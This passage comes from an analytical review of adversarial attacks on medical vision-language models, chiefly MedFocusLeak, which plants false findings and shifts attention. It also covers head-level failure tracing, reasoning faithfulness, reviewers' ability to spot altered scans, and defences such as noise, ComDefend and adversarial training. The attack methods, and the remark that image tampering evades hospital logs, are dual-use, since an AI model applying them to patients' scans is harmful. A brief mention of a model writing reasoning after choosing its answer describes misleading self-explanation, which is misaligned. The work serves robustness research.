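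Sadanandan and Behzadan give no occlusion correlation for either classifier, so they have no example of a model with a trustworthy heatmap to check the occlusion test against. They did run an insertion test on DenseNet121, revealing pixels in order of importance and measuring how quickly the prediction recovered. The heatmap scored 0.690, compared with 0.666 for a random order. This difference of 0.024 was statistically significant but no larger than the upper limit they report for the VLMs.

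Cross-modal attention is not available from CheXagent, a VLM specialised in chest X-rays, so Sadanandan and Behzadan hid the whole box drawn by the radiologist and compared the effect with that of hiding a random region of the same size. On VinDr-CXR, hiding the box reduced the margin by 0.568 more than hiding the random region. The difference was 0.692 when they blurred the regions instead of covering them in grey. On PadChest, the difference was only 0.038, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

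CheXagent's answers therefore depended on the annotated region in one collection but not detectably in the other. This matters for studying attacks because the test measures grounding without an attention map. Hiding the whole region at once also avoids the problem of large findings.

### Exchanging attention weights and values

Occlusion shows which pixels matter but does not separate the effect of the attention weights from that of the value vectors. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attention Maps*, separated them using two scans of the same patient, one taken before and one after the injection of a contrast agent, which makes some lesions easier to see. The scans line up, so corresponding patches show the same anatomy.

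Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B and MedGemma-4B on questions about liver CT, brain MRI and breast MRI. They then selected questions that a model answered incorrectly from the plain scan and correctly from the contrast scan. The attention maps for the two scans were similar even though the answers differed. On brain MRI, the maps' average cosine similarity was about 0.71 for both models.

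The researchers then exchanged either the attention weights or the value vectors between the two runs, in every layer, and left the other component alone. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points:

| Scans and model | Contrast weights into plain run | Contrast values into plain run | Plain weights into contrast run | Plain values into contrast run |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Liver CT, Qwen3-VL | +22.4 | +37.6 | −8.0 | −24.9 |
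| Liver CT, MedGemma | +34.8 | +57.8 | −12.3 | −32.1 |
| Brain MRI, Qwen3-VL | +15.8 | +26.6 | −6.9 | −10.8 |
| Brain MRI, MedGemma | +22.3 | +46.2 | −11.5 | −22.5 |
| Breast MRI, Qwen3-VL | +14.7 | +41.7 | −13.2 | −25.0 |
| Breast MRI, MedGemma | +21.2 | +54.6 | −9.2 | −32.5 |

Exchanging values had the larger effect in all 12 comparisons, but the attention weights also mattered. Every selected answer from the plain scan was initially wrong, so the 34.8-point gain on liver CT means that new attention weights alone corrected about a third of these MedGemma answers. This is some of the best evidence that attention weights can change a medical VLM's answer.

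The size of the effect is less certain because of how Zhao and colleagues selected the questions. On liver CT, exchanging the weights raised the average probability of the correct answer by only 1.4 to 1.8 points, and exchanging the values raised it by 3.7 to 5.5 points. For such small changes to correct so many answers, many of the original answers must have been close to a tie. Almost any disturbance can change an answer that close, from wrong to right or from right to wrong, and the table shows changes in both directions.

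Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-VL on questions it had answered correctly only from the plain scan. Values again had the larger effect, but this doesn't rule out a general disturbance either. Inserting attention weights from an unrelated patient would show how much of the effect depends on where the weights direct attention.

The choice of scans also biases the result toward values. A contrast agent changes how a lesion looks much more than where it is, so the two attention maps are similar and exchanging them is a small intervention. The experiment therefore shows which component carries the difference between these scans, but not what would happen if an attack moved most of the attention away from a lesion.

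In another test, Zhao and colleagues gave the plain run the contrast values and added noise to its attention weights. With 50% noise, the gain on liver CT fell from 57.8 to 49.2 points for MedGemma and from 37.6 to 32.1 points for Qwen3-VL, so useful values can help even when attention is imprecise. But the noise scattered attention over the image without changing the total, whereas an attack might concentrate it on a false finding.

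When Zhao and colleagues exchanged components in one layer at a time, exchanges in the middle layers had the largest effects, and those in the first and last layers had little. An attack that moved attention only in the last layers might therefore change the heatmap without changing the answer.

### Blocking attention in one layer

In *How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) changed attention weights in HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, a medical VLM, without swapping scans. They first identified the 20 attention heads whose maps best matched annotated objects in ordinary photographs. For each medical image, they averaged the maps from these heads to find the half of the patches with the least attention. They then blocked the question's tokens from receiving information from those patches, in layer 16 only.

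Average accuracy on four sets of medical questions rose from 65.3% to 68.4%. Most of the improvement came from PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images, where accuracy rose from 60.7% to 67.6%. On SLAKE, which covers radiology images, it rose only from 76.5% to 76.9%. Because they added no medical knowledge, Liu and colleagues conclude that poor grounding is one cause of the model's errors.

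The experiment shows that changing attention in a single layer can change answers. It is weaker evidence that particular regions had misled the model. Average accuracy stayed between 68.0% and 68.4% whether the researchers blocked about 30% of the patches or about 90%. If the benefit came from removing specific distractions, the amount blocked should probably have mattered more. Blocking randomly chosen patches would help show whether the benefit depends on which patches are blocked.

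### Failures traced to a few heads

An average over many heads can also hide a few that affect the answer. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *CRAFT*, looked for such heads by tracing two kinds of failure in medical VLMs, which they call arbitration failure and brake failure. In arbitration failure, a model answers correctly from an image but changes its answer when the prompt includes an added false sentence. In brake failure, a model still gives a diagnosis when the diagnostic region is blacked out, even though it could answer "unknown".

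For arbitration failure, Zhu and colleagues used a margin $\delta$, the log-probability of the wrong answer minus that of the correct one. They ran the model without the false sentence and saved the output of each layer. They then ran it with the sentence and replaced the output of one layer $l$ with the saved version. The layer's score is the part of the sentence's effect that this removes:

$$S(l) = |\delta_{\text{conflict}} - \delta_{\text{clean}}| - |\delta_{\text{patched}}(l) - \delta_{\text{clean}}|.$$

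In Hulu-Med 4B, a medical VLM with 36 layers, the scores were high in layers 12 to 17. Zhu and colleagues then reduced the output of individual heads almost to zero. They selected the heads for which this weakened the false sentence's effect but did little harm to ordinary answers, which left six of the model's 1,152 heads.

The researchers tested these heads on questions they had not used to find them. When the false sentence came before a question from VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions, Hulu-Med followed it 44.6% of the time. Removing the six heads reduced this to 14.4%. Removing six random heads reduced it only to 40.8%, so the effect depended on which heads were removed.

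Brake failure involved different heads, mostly in layers 31 to 35. Hulu-Med answered "unknown" to 37.9% of SLAKE questions when the diagnostic region was hidden. This share rose to 65.2% when Zhu and colleagues removed six selected heads and to 45.5% when they removed six random ones. These results don't establish whether such edits could protect a model in use.

The selected heads do not account for every failure. When the false sentence came immediately before the answer, Hulu-Med followed it 98.2% of the time with the six arbitration heads and 70.3% of the time without them. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a sentence in this position has a shorter route to the answer that bypasses these heads.

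A simple classifier trained on the model's internal vectors could detect conflicting evidence in the prompt by about layers 17 to 21. A second could predict whether the model would follow the false sentence, but it worked best three to five layers later. Removing the arbitration heads made the second classifier much less accurate but did not impair the first. The heads therefore seem to affect whether the model acts on the false sentence, while other parts detect the conflict.

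The experiment by Zhu and colleagues cannot show whether a head's attention weights or its values caused the failure, because switching off the head removes both. The failures also came from false text and blacked-out regions, not from small changes to pixels. A written finding planted in the background of a scan might act through some of the same heads, but they did not test this.

### Why an attention objective could still help

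In MedFocusLeak, adding an attention-shift objective made the attack more effective. This is compatible with the finding that attention maps reveal little about which patches matter, because the two results concern different quantities. The formula for an attention head shows how both can be true.

If hiding patch $j$ changes its value from $v_j$ to $v_j'$ and leaves the weights alone, the head's output falls by

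$$a_j (v_j - v_j').$$

If an attacker instead moves an amount $\Delta$ of attention from patch $j$ to patch $k$, the output changes by

$$\Delta (v_k - v_j).$$

Suppose a lesion patch has an attention weight of 0.1 and a value of +1, a background patch has a weight of 0.5 and a value of 0, and all other patches are neutral. Hiding the lesion patch reduces the output from 0.1 to 0, but hiding the background patch has no effect. Attention and causal importance therefore rank the two patches in opposite orders.

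But moving 0.08 of the attention from the lesion to the background would still reduce the output to 0.02. Attention weights also determine how much a planted false finding affects the output, as in the 16-patch example. Both effects can occur even when the map does not reliably show where the real evidence is.

This removes the logical conflict, but it does not show that MedFocusLeak works by moving attention. At least three other explanations are possible.

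One explanation is that the objective also changes the values, because an attacker can move attention only by altering pixels. The larger effect of values in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues fits this explanation. An example in *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector* (2025) also fits. The attack aimed to make a brown house appear red to a model. It raised the similarity between the image and "red" from 0.18 to 0.36, and the attention map for "red" highlighted the house itself. One photograph cannot establish the general pattern, but it shows that an attack can change what a model detects at a location without drawing attention elsewhere.

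To test what causes MedFocusLeak's wrong answers, one could run the model on the attacked scan with the clean scan's attention weights restored. If moved attention is the cause, this should correct the answer even though the altered values remain. If changed values are the cause, the answer should stay wrong, and restoring the clean values should correct it.

Alternatively, the attack might affect a few important heads. The average map might then change very little, which would explain why average attention is a poor guide to causes. Restoring the clean weights in those heads should correct the answer, while restoring them in the same number of random heads should not. CRAFT makes it plausible that so few heads could matter. However, MedFocusLeak optimises an average computed on surrogates, without information about the target's heads. It would have to shift attention broadly enough to affect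 the important heads by chance, or the surrogates and the target would need similar heads.

The objective might also work by disrupting the image's features in general. If so, an unrelated objective that changed the image by the same amount should help the attack just as much. The wrong answers should also rarely match the planted finding, and the model should become worse at locating healthy organs.

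*VEAttack* (2025) provides evidence that general disruption can damage localisation. It describes an attack on the vision encoder alone. With a budget of 2/255, the attack reduced ReCLIP's accuracy on the RefCOCO validation set of photographs from 48.2% to 27.1%. ReCLIP uses CLIP to find objects from a description. Its image encoder has no text-to-patch attention, so the attack must have worked through the image features.

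General disruption fits MedFocusLeak less well in one respect. It should often produce answers that make no medical sense. The judge was told to score such answers low, yet the attention-shift objective raised the scores. Changed values are the better-supported alternative, because Zhao and colleagues measured their effect in medical VLMs. But in the same experiment, attention weights alone could change many answers, so values and weights may work together.

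### Localisation before and after an attack

No published study appears to have measured localisation in a medical VLM before and after an adversarial attack. The closest work is by Kwak and colleagues, who compared attention before and after an attack but used a general model and photographs.

The measures already exist. Liu and colleagues assembled nearly 14,000 medical images with boxes and about 28,000 questions that require the model to look inside them. Three clinicians helped to design and check the questions. One of the measures is the attention ratio, which divides the attention inside the box by the amount it would receive if attention were spread evenly:

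$$\text{AR} = \frac{\text{share of attention inside the box}}{\text{share of the image's area inside the box}}.$$

Evenly spread attention would give a ratio of 1. In the earlier example, the pneumothorax covered five of 256 patches and received 52% of the attention, so the ratio would be about 27.

The ratio does not show how attention is distributed inside the box. If one of the five patches received all 52%, the ratio would be the same. Liu and colleagues therefore also used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the attention map with an ideal map spread evenly over the box. With $n$ patches in the box and $A_j$ as the share of attention on patch $j$, it is

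$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_{j \in \text{box}} \frac{1}{n} \log \frac{1/n}{A_j}.$$

A lower divergence means a closer match. The divergence is 0.65 if the five patches share the 52% equally, and much larger if one patch receives nearly all of it.

Liu and colleagues found that attention in eight medical VLMs matched the boxes less well on medical images than on photographs. LLaVA-1.5, a general model, also did worse on medical images. But the divergence used to measure this match depends on the size of the box. Attention spread evenly across the image gives a divergence of 3.9 for a box that covers 2% of the image and 1.4 for one that covers 25%. A comparison between lesions and everyday objects is therefore fair only if their boxes are similar in size. Comparing the same scan before and after an attack would not have this problem.

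Measuring attention would only be a first step. Kwak and colleagues used one map averaged over all the heads in layer 29 of Qwen3-VL-8B, which could miss a change in a few heads or in an earlier layer. Researchers would also need to hide the diagnostic region in both the original and the attacked scan. If the attack makes the model ignore that region, hiding it should affect the answer much less after the attack than before. If hiding it has the same effect as before, the model is still using the region, even if the attention map highlights a different area.

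The exchange experiment would be even more informative. A clean scan and its attacked version suit the method that Zhao and colleagues used well, because each patch shows the same anatomy in both and only the perturbation differs. Researchers could use Qwen2.5-VL or InternVL, two of MedFocusLeak's targets with public weights. They could restore the clean attention weights and the clean values separately, first in every head and then in selected ones, and count how many diagnoses recover.

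## Written diagnoses, reasoning steps and the judgement of readers

A clinician using a medical VLM sees the scan and the model's text but not the attention weights. The danger of an attack therefore depends on what kind of error appears in the text, how believable the error is, and whether anyone would notice that the image has changed.

### Errors in the published examples

Ghosh and colleagues describe two of MedFocusLeak's results. In one, the attack changed a model's answer for a skin image from a possible melanocytic lesion to malignant melanoma. In the other, it changed a model's answer for a brain MRI from a possible tumour to a completely normal scan.

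The error on the brain MRI is a missed finding, which is probably more dangerous because a normal result gives nobody a reason to order further tests. On the skin image, the attack changes the severity of the diagnosis. A melanocytic lesion is a growth of pigment-producing cells, which may be an ordinary mole, and melanoma is the malignant form. The two answers are compatible, so we can't tell whether the attack made the answer worse without knowing the true diagnosis.

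The instructions that Ghosh and colleagues gave to GPT 4.0, which both writes the false findings and judges the results, mention two other kinds of error:

| Error | Example | Source of the example |
|---|---|---|
| Missed finding | Possible brain tumour becomes a normal scan | Model's answer |
| Changed severity | Possible melanocytic lesion becomes malignant melanoma | Model's answer |
| Changed side | "Left" becomes "right" | Instructions for writing false findings |
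| Invented finding | A broken thigh bone appears in an answer about a chest X-ray | Instructions for the judge |

If an attack makes the model diagnose a broken thigh bone from a chest scan, the judge should treat the attack as failed because the diagnosis has nothing to do with the chest. An invented lung nodule would fit the scan and could score highly. MTR, the judge's rating of how far a diagnosis changed, therefore tends to be higher for errors that a clinician might believe and low or zero for absurd ones, which a clinician would be more likely to catch.

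The missed tumour is a larger change than the few-word edits GPT 4.0 is supposed to make. GPT 4.0 may have replaced the mention of the tumour with a statement that the brain was normal, which the attacked model then repeated. Or the attack may have weakened the evidence for the tumour, and the model defaulted to a normal result.

The paper's appendix contains 15 more examples. According to the captions, six are MRI scans, four are mammograms, two are CT scans, two are chest X-rays and one is an ultrasound image. Four of the answers come from Qwen2.5-VL and one from MedVLM-R1. A resident doctor in community medicine helped check the examples.

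Six models each answered for 1,000 attacked images, so these 15 cases are 0.25% of about 6,000 answers. Ghosh and colleagues present all 15 as successful attacks. The examples show that such errors can happen, but not how often, or whether missed findings are more common than changes of side. They also cannot show that the attack caused a particular error, because answers can change without an attack.

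### Errors without an attack

VLMs also overlook visible anatomy in unaltered images. In *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025) matched 100 images of unusual anatomy with 100 images of typical anatomy. The unusual cases included extra fingers, organs on the opposite side of the body, and horseshoe kidneys, in which the two kidneys have fused. The researchers asked 25 VLMs and three medical students simple questions, such as which side of the body the tip of the heart was on.

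| | Accuracy on typical anatomy | Accuracy on unusual anatomy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average of 25 models | 71% | 28% |
| GPT-5 | 79.9% | 43.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.0% | 40.0% |
| MedGemma 4B | 69.9% | 33.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 43.9% | 37.0% |
| Medical students | 91.2% | 83.0% |

MedGemma 4B and Gemma 3 4B have the same architecture. The medical version was 26 percentage points more accurate than Gemma 3 on typical anatomy but slightly less accurate on unusual anatomy. It may have learned what bodies usually look like without getting better at detecting exceptions.

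Many of the wrong answers would have been right for a typical body. Models reported two separate kidneys in 96% of cases where the patient had a single fused kidney, and counted five fingers in 74% of cases where the patient had extra fingers. When Mayer and colleagues let leading models answer "Unsure", the models did so for only 2.5% of the unusual images, so a clinician would rarely have been warned.

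The expectation can also come from the prompt. When prompts falsely suggested unusual anatomy, the pattern reversed, and the models failed on typical images. This fits the theory that dilution can make a model fall back on its default answer. If an expectation can override a clearly visible kidney, even a modest loss of visual evidence might be enough to trigger that fallback.

However, models do not always default to "normal". Mayer and colleagues also asked models whether anything in an image was atypical, and the models said yes for most of both the typical and the unusual images. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model on this test, named the relevant feature in only 34.1% of the unusual images that it had called atypical. A loss of evidence could therefore lead to a missed finding or a false alarm, depending on the question.

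Mayer and colleagues chose anatomy that contradicts models' priors, so their figure of 28% does not estimate how often VLMs miss tumours. The test also does not show whether the vision encoder loses the information or the language model receives it but fails to use it. Still, with error rates this high on unaltered images, it is essential to know whether a model was right before an attack.

### Whether reasoning models resist better

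Ghosh and colleagues claim that reasoning models, which work through a chain of thought before answering, resist attacks better than other models. They cite MedFocusLeak's MAS, which combines MTR with image similarity. MAS was 0.34 on MedVLM-R1 and 0.40 on Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 0.67 on InternVL. Image similarity was the same for all three, so the difference comes entirely from MTR.

The other attacks also scored lower on these two models. Averaged over all six attacks, MTR was 0.33 on MedVLM-R1 and 0.34 on Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 0.64 on InternVL. The most effective attack on either reasoning model scored below the least effective attack on InternVL. In mammography, however, MedFocusLeak scored higher on MedVLM-R1 (0.41) than on BioMedLlama-Vision (0.29), which Ghosh and colleagues do not count as a reasoning model.

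MedVLM-R1 differs from InternVL in size as well as in its use of reasoning. Pan, Liu and colleagues (*MedVLM-R1*, 2025) started from Qwen2-VL-2B, a general model with 2 billion parameters, whereas the InternVL model has 8 billion. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on 600 multiple-choice questions about MRI scans. The model earned up to one point for using the required format and up to one for choosing the correct option. The reward did not depend on whether its reasoning was sound.

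Pan and colleagues found that MedVLM-R1 did substantially worse on questions without answer options. Ghosh and colleagues mainly tested written findings, which also have no options. A model that does poorly on this task could still look robust, because if it writes the same vague description before and after an attack, the judge finds no meaningful change and gives a low score. LLaVA-RAD, which gave nearly all the same answers without the X-ray, would look robust for the same reason.

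MedVLM-R1's results on different types of scan are consistent with this explanation. In tests by Pan and colleagues, its accuracy was 95% on MRI, 70% on CT and 69% on X-rays. MedFocusLeak's MTR was also highest on MRI, at 0.44, compared with 0.39 on CT and 0.38 on X-rays, so the attack changed the answers most where the model was most accurate. But MTR was also higher on MRI than on CT or X-rays for Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL, so MRI scans may simply be easier to attack.

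The model's written reasoning can also be too thin to offer much protection. In one case, it wrote only that it would analyse the spine MRI, and then chose the correct option. In others, its reasoning steps supported a different option from the one it chose. Pan and colleagues suggest that the model may sometimes choose an answer first and then write an explanation to fit it.

Gemini 2.5 Pro is a large commercial system, so it differs from InternVL in many ways too. GPT-5 had the same average MTR as Gemini, and Mayer and colleagues classify both as reasoning models. But both are closed, and their image encoders may have less in common with the attack's CLIP surrogates than InternVL's does. That difference alone could make a transfer attack less effective.

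A fairer test would vary the amount of reasoning within one model. Mayer and colleagues did this with GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro on unaltered images, and each model's accuracy on unusual anatomy varied by only 1 to 4 percentage points. They argue that extra reasoning cannot recover information that a model never extracted from the image. The same limit would apply if an attack damaged the image features before the reasoning began.

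Pan and colleagues also trained a second version of Qwen2-VL-2B on the same 600 questions to answer without writing any reasoning. Attacking both versions would rule out size, architecture and training questions as explanations for any difference in the results. The difference could still come from reinforcement learning, so the comparison would also need to include MedVLM-R1 with its reasoning turned off.

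Evidence from general-purpose models suggests that reasoning can even reduce robustness. *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (2025) found that visual chain of thought, in which the reasoning draws on selected parts of the image, makes answers more accurate but also more sensitive to changes in the image. Adding Grounding DINO, a separate model that locates objects from a description, improved robustness, which suggests that some of the errors began when the model selected the wrong region.

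*Med-R1* (2025), a study of reasoning in medical VLMs across eight types of image, found that the value of reasoning for accuracy depended on its quality and its fit with the medical task. The type of reasoning may therefore matter more than whether a model reasons at all. This finding was not based on adversarial attacks, so it does not settle whether better reasoning would make a model harder to attack.

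### When one step is wrong

Written reasoning could protect a model if later steps corrected an early mistake, or it could carry the mistake into the diagnosis. In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) studied how closely answers follow the reasoning before them. They tested LLaVA-Med and MedGemma 4B on 1,000 VQA-RAD questions each. Their main results come from questions with a fixed set of answers, mostly yes or no.

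Bhowal and colleagues first had each model write its reasoning and an answer. GPT-4o-mini then changed one clinical detail in the reasoning, such as "enlarged" to "normal", and recorded the answer that the edited version implied. The researchers kept the scan the same, inserted the edited reasoning as though the model had just written it, and had the model produce only the final answer.

They kept the cases in which the edit implied a different answer from the model's baseline answer. The main score is the share of these cases in which the model adopted the implied answer:

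$$\text{MFS} = \frac{\text{answers that changed to the implied answer}}{\text{cases where the edit implied a different answer}}.$$

The Mediation Faithfulness Score was 73.5% for LLaVA-Med and 61.6% for MedGemma. Rewording the reasoning without changing its clinical meaning altered only 3.3% and 0.5% of their answers, respectively, so the models were responding to the changed clinical detail.

When Bhowal and colleagues instead put the edited reasoning in the prompt and labelled it as evidence, the scores fell to 33.3% and 55.9%. LLaVA-Med was therefore much more likely to follow a false statement in its own reasoning than the same statement in the prompt.

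The scores also depended on which detail changed:

| Detail changed in the model's reasoning | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---:|---:|
| Presence or absence of a finding | 86.0% | 74.3% |
| Size | 72.5% | 63.5% |
| Diagnosis | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Location | 54.5% | 42.1% |
| Density | 47.1% | 38.5% |
| Side of the body | 17.2% | 47.4% |

Several of these percentages, including the one for diagnosis in MedGemma, come from fewer than 25 cases. LLaVA-Med followed changes of side least often. Bhowal and colleagues say the same of MedGemma, but their results show that it followed changes of location and density even less often.

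The result for presence or absence is the most worrying for an attacked scan. If the attack led a model to write "no mass is visible" in its first step, the final answer would probably agree, even if the mass remained visible in the image. A clinician who checked the reasoning against the answer would see no sign of the error, because the two would be consistent and both wrong.

This is an inference, because Bhowal and colleagues edited text and did not attack any images. The unaltered scan still supported the original answer. When they replaced it with a grey image in tests with the labelled evidence, the share of answers that changed rose from 55.9% to 68.3% in MedGemma and from 36.3% to 38.7% in LLaVA-Med. The scan had therefore kept some answers from changing. An attacked scan might prevent fewer changes, since the alteration that caused the early error could also support the wrong answer.

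However, the models had to answer immediately after the edited text, so they had no chance to correct it. The reasoning was also short, averaging 11 words for LLaVA-Med and 30 for MedGemma, which means the edited detail may be the answer itself. A model that writes several paragraphs might use the scan again and correct the contradiction, but it might also base more steps on the mistake.

If attention shifts while the model writes its first observation, the final diagnosis may depend mostly on that sentence, and attention to the image could look normal by the time the model names the disease. An attention map taken only at the final answer could miss the shift, so researchers would need to measure attention at every step. When they run the test that restores the clean scan's attention weights, they would also need to start from the first word of the reasoning.

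### What the interns noticed

Ghosh and colleagues also asked three medical interns to rate the results of three attacks, under the supervision of a senior medical expert. The interns reviewed 30 cases for each image type. They compared a model's answers before and after the attack and rated how well the altered image preserved the quality of the original. Each scale ran from 1 to 5, and Ghosh and colleagues reported these averages:

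| Attack | Impact on the text | Image quality | Overall success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| M-Attack | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| FOA-Attack | 3.3 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| MedFocusLeak | 3.94 | 3.5 | 3.75 |

On the scale for impact on the text, 3 means mildly misleading but not clinically critical, and 5 means likely to cause a serious diagnostic error. The average of 3.94 supports the claim that MedFocusLeak can produce harmful answers. But Ghosh and colleagues do not say which model wrote the answers that the interns rated, which matters because MedFocusLeak's MTR varied widely between models.

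The interns rated the text impact of FOA-Attack slightly above that of M-Attack, but GPT 4.0 gave FOA-Attack a lower MTR on five of the six models. The scoring rules may explain this disagreement, because the interns could give a high rating to any harmful statement, while GPT 4.0 had to penalise answers that left the original medical context.

For image quality, 3 means the changes are noticeable but the scan is still interpretable, and 5 means the scan is indistinguishable from the original. MedFocusLeak's average of 3.5 is closer to "noticeable" than to "indistinguishable". That average requires at least 37.5% of the ratings to be below 5, and more than that unless all of those were 1. Ghosh and colleagues therefore use too strong a word when they call the changes "imperceptible".

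The interns' ratings support AvgSim as a rough measure of visible change, because both put the three attacks in the same order, with MedFocusLeak the least visible and FOA-Attack the most.

It is harder to say whether a clinician would notice the changes in practice. The interns compared each altered image with its original and may have been looking for differences. A clinician would normally have no original for comparison and might mistake a strange background texture for noise or compression. But an experienced radiologist might notice changes that an intern would miss. Ghosh and colleagues do not mention hiding the name of the attack from the interns, and knowing it could have influenced their ratings. In a better test of stealth, radiologists would try to pick out the altered scans from a mix of altered and unaltered ones.

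Ghosh and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, which indicates strong agreement between the interns. Kappa adjusts the observed agreement $p_o$ for the agreement expected by chance $p_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

If chance alone would produce 30% agreement, for example, a kappa of 0.82 would mean the raters agreed on about 87% of cases. The standard formula covers two raters, and Ghosh and colleagues do not explain how they applied it to three or which of the three scales the kappa describes. High agreement also doesn't make the ratings correct, because all three interns could misjudge a scan in the same way.

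### From experiments to clinical use

MedFocusLeak was tested on existing datasets in a controlled setting, so the results do not show that anyone has used the attack on a patient's scan. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that clinical images vary more than their test images and that the attack needs further testing with broader data and clinical experts.

A lack of reported incidents would be weak evidence that such attacks do not happen. According to *Attacking Medical Vision-Language Models with Query-Based Zero-Order Optimization*, a hospital can often detect text attacks by logging what users type, but alterations to an image can resemble the harmless effects of processing or encoding a scan. The wrong answer would not stand out either, since VLMs make similar errors on unaltered images. Investigators would probably need both the original scanner file and the exact image the model received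 to identify an attack.

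## Tests of defences

An altered scan is hard to recognise afterwards, so a hospital would want to stop an attack before it affects a diagnosis. Ghosh and colleagues tested MedFocusLeak against two image-cleaning methods. Other teams' defences for medical VLMs target different attacks or ordinary errors, so their effect on an attention-shift attack must mostly be inferred.

### Cleaning the image

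An adversarial perturbation depends on precise pixel values, so further small changes can weaken it. One defence adds Gaussian noise, which changes every pixel by a random amount. Another, ComDefend, compresses the image with one neural network and rebuilds it with a second, which removes fine detail that the perturbation may need. Both methods leave the VLM unchanged.

Ghosh and colleagues applied these defences to scans altered by MedFocusLeak and M-Attack. The table compares the approximate MTR they give for defended models with the undefended scores in their main results:

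| Model and attack | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-VL, MedFocusLeak | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, M-Attack | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| BioMedLlama-Vision, MedFocusLeak | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| BioMedLlama-Vision, M-Attack | 0.56 | 0.21 |

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that MedFocusLeak "remains effective under standard defenses", and it still outperformed M-Attack. But the defences cut its score by about a third on Qwen2.5-VL and by about half on BioMedLlama-Vision. M-Attack's score fell by almost exactly as much, so there is no sign that an attention-shift objective makes an attack harder to remove.

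The defended and undefended scores may come from different scans. Ghosh and colleagues do not state how many scans they used in this test, what types of image they included or how strong the noise was. A difference in scans matters little for Qwen2.5-VL, because MedFocusLeak's undefended MTR was at least 0.71 for every image type. But on BioMedLlama-Vision, the undefended MTR was only 0.29 for mammograms, so a sample made up almost entirely of mammograms could score 0.32 even if the defences had no effect.

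M-Attack's scores make that explanation unlikely. Its undefended MTR on mammograms was 0.03, so its average in such a sample would be about 0.07, not 0.21. The defences therefore probably lowered both scores, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

It is also unclear which answers the judge compared. If it compared an answer for the cleaned scan with one for the original, uncleaned scan, the cleaning itself could have changed some answers and raised MTR. The defences would then remove the attack better than the table suggests, but would also alter diagnoses themselves.

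The main drawback of cleaning is that noise or compression could hide a faint nodule or a thin pneumothorax line. Ghosh and colleagues do not report how accurate the defended models were on unaltered scans. A defence that made every answer vague would also lower MTR.

The discussion of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro emphasises AvgSim, which reportedly stayed higher for MedFocusLeak than for M-Attack. AvgSim can't show whether a defence protected either model's diagnosis.

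### Training on attacked scans

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks while it learns. Developers search for the perturbation $\delta$ that does the most damage within a limit $\epsilon$, then adjust the model's parameters $\theta$ to reduce that damage:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(\theta, x + \delta)\right].$$

Pramana, Ray and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMed-R1*, applied this method to Qwen3-VL-4B. They used OmniMedVQA, a collection of questions about eight types of medical image, with 71,333 questions for training and 17,662 for testing. The training loop begins with supervised examples:

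1. Take a scan, a question and the correct response.
2. Use five steps of projected gradient descent to find a perturbation that makes the correct response less likely.
3. Update the model to make the correct response more likely despite the perturbation.
4. Repeat, alternating between attacked and ordinary batches.

One version of the model, called Instruct, answers directly and receives only this training. The other, called Think, writes a chain of thought and also goes through a second stage, which uses a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimisation. The attack now looks for a perturbation that lowers the expected reward. The model writes several responses to the attacked input, and a separate reward model scores their reasoning. Training then makes responses with above-average scores more likely. For response $i$ with reward $r_i$, the size of the adjustment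 depends on

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward in the group and $s$ is approximately its standard deviation. The reward concerns the quality of the reasoning and not whether the final answer is correct. The reward model, ArmoRM, is based on a text model, so it presumably can't check the reasoning against the scan.

Pramana and colleagues compared both versions with models fine-tuned on unaltered scans and with models that had no fine-tuning on this collection:

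| Model | Accuracy on unaltered scans | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, no fine-tuning | 78.00% | 59.50% |
| MedGemma 4B, no fine-tuning | 68.75% | 54.38% |
| Instruct, ordinary fine-tuning | 95.43% | 26.07% |
| Think, ordinary fine-tuning | 94.25% | 25.14% |
| Instruct, adversarial training | 92.77% | 82.27% |
| Think, adversarial training | 91.47% | 84.45% |

Adversarial training raised Think's accuracy under attack from 25.14% to 84.45%. It lowered accuracy on unaltered scans by less than 3 percentage points, but that figure understates the effect on patients whose scans are not attacked, because Instruct's error rate on unaltered scans rose by more than half, from 4.57% to 7.23%. The training also took a third longer, at 192 hours per image type instead of 144, on 16 high-end GPUs.

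Ordinary fine-tuning appears to have made Qwen3-VL-4B much easier to attack. The model scored 59.50% under attack without fine-tuning and about 26% with it. The comparison is rough because the scores for models without fine-tuning are whole-number percentages for every image type, which suggests they were tested on a smaller sample. Still, high accuracy on unaltered scans does not imply robustness.

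The strength of the test attack is uncertain. Pramana and colleagues state the limit they used in training, 0.01, but not the one they used in testing. If most questions have four options, random guessing would produce an accuracy of 25%. A strong attack with access to the model's gradients should be able to push accuracy well below that by steering the model away from the correct option. Mozhegova and colleagues' attack on an image-only X-ray classifier reduced its score to zero.

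The training limit is also hard to compare with MedFocusLeak's. The method is described as perturbing the image, but in the list of settings the limit of 0.01 applies to input embeddings, the vectors that the model computes from its input. If the limit applied to pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, it would equal about 2.6/255, roughly a sixth of MedFocusLeak's limit.

### Whether reasoning adds protection

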